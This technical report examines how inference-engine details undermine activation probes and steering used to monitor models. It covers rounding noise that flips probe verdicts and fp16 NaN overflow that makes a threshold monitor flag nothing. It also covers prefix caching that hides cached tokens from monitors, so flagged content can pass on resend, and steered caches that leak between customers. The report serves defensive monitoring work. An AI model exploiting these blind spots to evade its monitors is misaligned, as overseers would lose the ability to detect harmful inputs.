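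Slight differences in computed values can change the output text. Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B-A22B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely token, and got 80 different answers. The answers were all the same for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With kernels that add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

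### How often a probe's verdict changes

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured the effect on probes that detect spam and the sentiment of film reviews. It tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B at batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16, in a 32-bit number format and two 16-bit formats, fp16 and bf16.

Changing only the batch size typically moved Llama's activations at the end of the prompt by 1.3% of their length in bf16 and 0.17% in fp16. The change was about eight times larger in bf16, as expected, because fp16 has three more bits of precision. ProbeX found a similar difference between programs, with a cosine of 0.9999, which corresponds to about 1.4%.

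Such differences change a probe's score only slightly. Bhandari and Wade measured an average stream length of 9.4 at one layer in Llama, and 1.3% of that is 0.12. A difference of that size in a random direction would change a unit-length probe's score by about 0.002, a twentieth of the earlier estimate for 4-bit quantization. Khatri found no systematic drift between batch sizes, but the noise was larger in directions where the activations vary more, so the real change in score could be somewhat larger than 0.002.

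Khatri then compared each probe's verdicts on the same examples between pairs of runs that differed in batch size, number format or both. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that changed.

| Where the probe reads | All examples | Generated text matched | Generated text differed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 0.08 | – | – | 0.04 |
| Generated token 5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 3.75 | 0.18 |
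| Generated token 10 | 1.64 | 0.13 | 7.48 | 0.23 |
| Generated token 20 | 2.76 | 0.15 | 12.87 | 0.31 |

The probes were very stable. Most of the changed verdicts came from examples where rounding had made the model choose a different token, so the probe was then applied to different text. When only the batch size changed in bf16, the two runs were on different tokens in 25% of examples by token 20, and 3.6% of verdicts changed. In fp16, 0.6% of verdicts changed, and in 32-bit, none of the 201,960 did. Many services choose tokens at random, so their answers would differ between runs even with exact arithmetic.

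Most of these changes don't show up in accuracy because they nearly cancel out. At token 20, 6,671 verdicts changed in one direction and 6,813 in the other. AUC changed by at most 0.05 percentage points.

Spam and film reviews are easy tasks, and Khatri expects safety probes with strict thresholds to be more sensitive. Production batches are also often much larger than 16, and the experiment didn't include quantized weights or models split across GPUs.

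The number format can also cause outright failure. The largest number fp16 can represent is 65,504, and Gemma-3-4B's activations exceed it. From the middle layer onward, every fp16 activation that Khatri recorded was NaN ("not a number"). Comparing NaN with a threshold always gives "false", so a monitor that flags scores above a threshold would flag nothing unless it checked for NaN separately.

### Borderline scores and reproducible audits

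Rounding noise can change a verdict only when the score is very close to the threshold. A borderline prompt could pass or fail depending on the server's load, so a user might get it through by resending it. Khatri's results suggest that few prompts are that close.

Audits are more vulnerable to these differences because an auditor who regenerates an answer to check an old verdict may get different text. In Khatri's tests, when the text differed, about 13% of verdicts had changed by token 20. Running the model on the stored text instead leaves only the rounding differences. Logging the original score also helps, since a score far from the threshold should fall on the same side when recomputed.

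An operator who needs exact reproduction can use kernels whose results don't depend on batch size, but they are slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's test with Qwen3-8B, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds normally and 42 seconds with the faster of its two deterministic versions, 62% longer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports 34% overhead for SGLang, which kept CUDA graphs, chunked prefill and prefix caching.

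vLLM's deterministic mode is still in beta. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* lists models tested with it, including DeepSeek-V3, gpt-oss-120b and some AWQ and FP8 versions of Qwen3, but doesn't say how much slower they run. On some GPUs, the mode replaces vLLM's usual compiled code with breakable CUDA graphs, so an operator should check that a probe still runs after turning it on.

These modes make results independent of the batch but not of the hardware or software version, so an exact audit requires the same type of GPU and the same release of the engine. Different programs can also produce identical results. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes matching vLLM to the training framework TorchTitan bit for bit, although vLLM had to run in eager mode. A probe rarely needs such exact agreement, especially if it was trained on activations from the serving engine.

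## Prefix caching and the tokens a monitor never sees

With prefix caching, the engine doesn't run the model on cached tokens, so a probe gets no activations for them and a steering vector can't act on them. With a fused kernel, the engine still runs the model on every token, though the kernel may not store every intermediate value.

### What the cache stores

The cache holds each layer's keys and values but not the residual stream. If the first 900 tokens of a 1,000-token prompt are in the cache, the model runs only on the last 100, which attend to the stored keys and values. If the whole prompt is cached, the engine still runs the model on the last token, because it needs that token's final residual stream to predict the first token of the answer.

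Two requests can share cached entries only if their prompts are identical from the first token onward, as *Mirage* (2026) explains, because a token's keys and values depend on everything before it. SGLang finds the longest match in a tree of token sequences, which LMSYS's *Unified Radix Cache* (2026) describes. vLLM instead computes a key for each full block:

block key = hash(previous block's key, tokens in this block, extras)

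The extras include the LoRA adapter's ID and an optional "salt", a string that an operator can attach to requests to keep their caches separate.

vLLM's *Enable Prefix Caching with Hidden-State I/O (Multi-round / Service Scenarios)* (2026), a proposal from a developer, gives an example of the missing activations. For a 57-token prompt, the engine returned hidden states for all 57 tokens without prefix caching, but only 25 with it. The missing 32 tokens would fill exactly two blocks of 16.

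*Compositional Performance Modeling of LLM Inference Clusters with Hierarchical KV Caching* (2026) reports that the cache supplied 40% to 64% of input tokens for questions about documents and 58% to 81% for coding agents.

### Which probes lose tokens

A probe on the last prompt token still works with prefix caching. In *ProbeX*'s tests on SGLang, the last token's activations with and without caching had a cosine similarity of 0.99997. That corresponds to a difference of about 0.8% of the vector's length, less than the 1.3% Khatri measured when only the batch size changed.

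If a probe combines scores from the whole prompt, skipping the cached tokens can make the result too high or too low. Suppose the 900 cached tokens have an average score of 0.1 and a maximum of 0.9, and the 100 new tokens have an average of 0.3 and a maximum of 0.5. Scoring only the new tokens gives an average of 0.3 instead of 0.12, and a maximum of 0.5 instead of 0.9.

| Probe | Score from all 1,000 tokens | Score from the 100 new tokens | Threshold | Effect of caching |
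|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.2 | A false alarm |
| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | A missed detection |

The result also depends on whether an earlier request left the prefix in the cache, so the same prompt could pass at one time and fail at another.

ProbeX found that, on a workload of requests with a shared prefix, monitors reading tokens before the last one missed 94.4% of those tokens, because the engine computed only about one token in 18 and took the rest from the cache. The cached share measured for documents and coding agents was smaller, but a monitor would still miss about half the input or more in most cases.

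Tokens in the model's answer are new when the model generates them, so a monitor can read them all. In the next turn, however, they become part of the cached history.

### When the gap matters

The gap is harmless if the cached text is a fixed system prompt that the operator has already checked. Those tokens come before anything the user writes, so their activations are the same in every request apart from rounding and can't help distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The operator should still train the probe and set its threshold using only the tokens after the system prompt. Otherwise the average will shift whenever the cache is empty.

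Long documents are riskier. A document may have entered the cache before the operator turned the monitor on, or through another service that shares the cache but has no monitor. If a user later asked about that document, the probe would run only on the question.

A probe that monitors the first request can still miss the same content in a later one if the engine doesn't keep the probe's result. Suppose a maximum-score probe flags a document and the operator rejects the request. vLLM caches each block of tokens as soon as it is full, and the block can stay in the cache after the request ends. If the user sends the document again with a different question, the probe misses the part it flagged the first time.

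Nearly every turn of a conversation relies on the cache. Across several models and workloads, *FrontierReplay* (2026) found that 79% to 100% of reusable tokens were in prefixes that ended at the boundary of an earlier turn. A monitor can account for these cached tokens by carrying a running score from turn to turn, such as the moving average that Anthropic uses. But if the user edits an earlier message, the running score will include text that is no longer in the conversation. The monitor then needs the score from just before the edited message.

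### Ways to close the gap

| Remedy | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute the cached tokens | About 2.2 times lower throughput on ProbeX's workload | Measured by *ProbeX* |
| Store probe scores with the cache | 4 bytes per token, and new scores after each probe update | Apparently untested |
| Store hidden states with the cache | 8 KiB per token for one layer of Llama-3.1-8B at 16 bits | Built for multimodal models, apparently untested for monitoring |
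| Read only the last token | Possibly lower accuracy | ProbeX confirmed that caching preserves the activation |
| Add a short suffix and read the probe there | A few extra tokens per request | Tested against typos, not for caching |

How much recomputing slows a server depends on how much of the server's time goes to prefill. ProbeX's server had to process about 18 times as many prompt tokens, but generating answers took as long as before. If prefill time is proportional to the number of tokens, a 2.2-fold slowdown implies that prefill had taken only about 7% of the time with caching on. For a service where prefill takes 30%, the same calculation gives a sixfold slowdown. An operator could limit the slowdown by recomputing only the requests that need a full check.

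The engine could instead store the probe scores, which would take very little memory. In Llama-3.1-8B, the keys and values for a block of 16 tokens take 2 MiB, while 16 probe scores take 64 bytes. The scores can share the block's cache key, and because that key depends on all the text before the block, they would remain correct if a conversation branched. In the earlier example, the engine would look up the 900 old scores and average them with the 100 new ones to get the correct value of 0.12.

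Each stored score needs the version number of the probe that produced it. When an operator retrains the probe, the old scores become invalid even though the cached keys and values are still usable. The monitor has to treat those scores as missing and have the engine recompute the tokens.

Storing the hidden states avoids this problem because a new probe can score them without running the model again. One layer's states take up about 6% as much memory as Llama-3.1-8B's key-value cache. LMCache, a library that lets several servers share cached keys and values, already offers a store for hidden states. The store is for models in which one stage, such as speech generation, needs another stage's activations. According to LMCache's *Hidden states*, the states have their own pool of CPU memory, so they never push keys and values out of the cache.

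LMCache can still delete a token's hidden states while keeping its keys and values. It then returns states only up to the first gap, and a monitor would have to detect that the rest are missing. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching in Omni Models* describes a similar store that keeps the last hidden states of each stage, but most probes read a middle layer. vLLM's `extract_hidden_states` can read middle layers. Schmitt-Ulms explains that it works with prefix caching because it keeps the states in the same paged memory system as the key-value cache.

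Reading only the last token needs no extra storage, but it makes the probe depend on a single position. *Latent Undertow* found that about three common typos per message lowered the recall of a single-position prompt-injection probe by 12 percentage points at a 1% false-alarm rate. Probes that combined several positions lost only about 3.8 points when the typos were spread through the message, but these are the probes that miss tokens when the prefix is cached.

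*Latent Undertow* copies the cache, adds a short fixed suffix after the user's message and reads the probe there, to keep the reading point away from typos. This method also suits cached prompts, since the model only has to process the suffix. *Prefix Probing* (2025) also detects harmful content by adding short texts to a cached prompt. With ten texts of five tokens each, the model would process 50 extra tokens, whether the prompt had 100 tokens or 16,000.

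### Steering changes what the cache contains

Steering one layer changes the keys and values of all later layers, so the contents of the cache depend on the steering. For example, suppose the next layer turns a state (h₁, h₂) into the value vector (h₁ + h₂, h₁ − h₂). An unsteered state of (2, 2) gives (4, 0). Adding the steering vector (1.5, −0.5) changes the state to (3.5, 1.5) and the value to (5, 2). The cache then holds (5, 2), and every request that reuses the entry gets the steered value.

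Suppose two customers use the same model and the same 2,000-token system prompt. Customer A's requests should have a refusal vector added at every token, and customer B's should have no steering.

- If B's request comes first, the engine caches the unsteered prompt. A's request reuses it, so the vector acts only on A's new tokens and will probably have less effect than it did in testing.
- If A's request comes first, B's request attends to 2,000 steered tokens. The model may refuse more of B's requests, although nobody asked for that.

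The engine reports no error in either case, and the outcome depends on which request arrives first. vLLM's documentation doesn't list steering among the extra values in a block's key, so a steering tool has to add it to the key.

Apparently, nobody has measured the effect of accidentally sharing a steered cache. The closest evidence is from LoRA adapters. In *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained one adapter to label the sentiment of reviews normally and another to give the opposite labels. When the second adapter used a cache built with the first, its accuracy fell from 94% to 64%. In a related test, replacing a quarter of the cached prompt (33 tokens) lowered accuracy from 92% to 76%, and replacing more made little further difference.

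Those adapters were designed to produce conflicting outputs, but when an instruction-tuned model reused its base model's cache, accuracy stayed at 94%. The damage from reusing a steered cache could therefore range from negligible to severe, depending on how strongly the vector changes the model's representation of the shared text.

### Separate caches and the reuse they lose

The fix is to give each combination of steering vector, layer, strength and token positions its own cache keys. In vLLM, an operator can do this by assigning each combination a different cache salt. vLLM adds the salt to the first block's key, and each later key depends on the one before it, so requests with different salts share no cached blocks.

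Salting the cache works within one server, but Song and colleagues found that three components for sharing vLLM's cache between servers ignored the salt. They also found that SGLang identified an adapter by its name and file path, so it kept using the old adapter's cache after someone replaced the file's contents. The cache key for a steering setting should therefore include a hash of the vector, not just a name such as "refusal".

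Giving each steering setting its own cache key means storing the same text several times. A 2,000-token system prompt takes 250 MiB in Llama-3.1-8B, so four steering settings would need 1,000 MiB. In Song and colleagues' tests, storage grew in proportion to the number of configurations. When the copies no longer fit in a limited store, the time to the first token rose from 24 to 65 milliseconds and throughput fell from 42 to 15 requests per second. Using a few fixed steering strengths would allow much more cache reuse than using a different strength for every user.

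Steering only the generated tokens leaves the prompt's cache unsteered, so all users can share it. But vLLM also caches full blocks of generated text, so the next turn can reuse blocks from a steered answer. To separate these from unsteered blocks, the cache key would have to change at the point where steering begins. vLLM's cache salt can't do this because it applies from the first block.

Blum and colleagues say that ORIGAMI doesn't yet support different methods for requests that share a prefix cache. This limits per-user steering in services where all users share a system prompt.

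### Steering by editing the cache

Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, use the cache itself to steer. After prefill, they edit the keys and values of one token near the end of the prompt, at every layer:

K ← K + c_k S_k

V ← V + c_v S_v

S_k and S_v are differences of means between prompts whose examples include step-by-step reasoning and prompts whose examples give only the answer. The constants c_k and c_v set the strength of the edit. Decoding then proceeds normally, and each new token attends to the edited entry.

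The researchers tested six models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters on four reasoning benchmarks. With greedy decoding, cache steering beat the unsteered model in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, and beat ordinary activation steering in 19. It beat adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt in only 13. A developer who wants more reasoning could often get a similar benefit from a prompt, which needs no special support from the engine.

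Belitsky and colleagues measured about 10 milliseconds per token with or without cache steering, and 15 with activation steering. Much of cache steering's speed advantage would disappear in an engine that records activation steering in its CUDA graph, as ORIGAMI does. Cache steering also made answers longer. Llama-3.1-8B's average rose from 156 tokens to 297, so a full answer took longer even though the time per token was about the same.

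Cache steering also works only within a range of strengths. On Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy was 53.7% without steering, peaked at 55.0% with a value strength of 6, and fell below 52% at strengths above 8. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) edits only the values, because keys also encode each token's position and editing them does more damage. On both models it tested, editing the middle third of the layers worked as well as editing all of them. Belitsky and colleagues tested their method on reasoning, not on refusal or toxicity, so it is unclear how well it would work as a safety measure.

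Cache steering works well with prefix caching because requests can still share everything before the edit, which comes near the end of the prompt. The engine would have to copy the edited block (2 MiB in Llama-3.1-8B) and keep it out of the ordinary cache. vLLM has no public interface for editing cache blocks, according to a January 2026 answer in the forum thread *Exposing KV cache for recomposition / reuse beyond prefix caching?*, so an operator would need to modify the engine.
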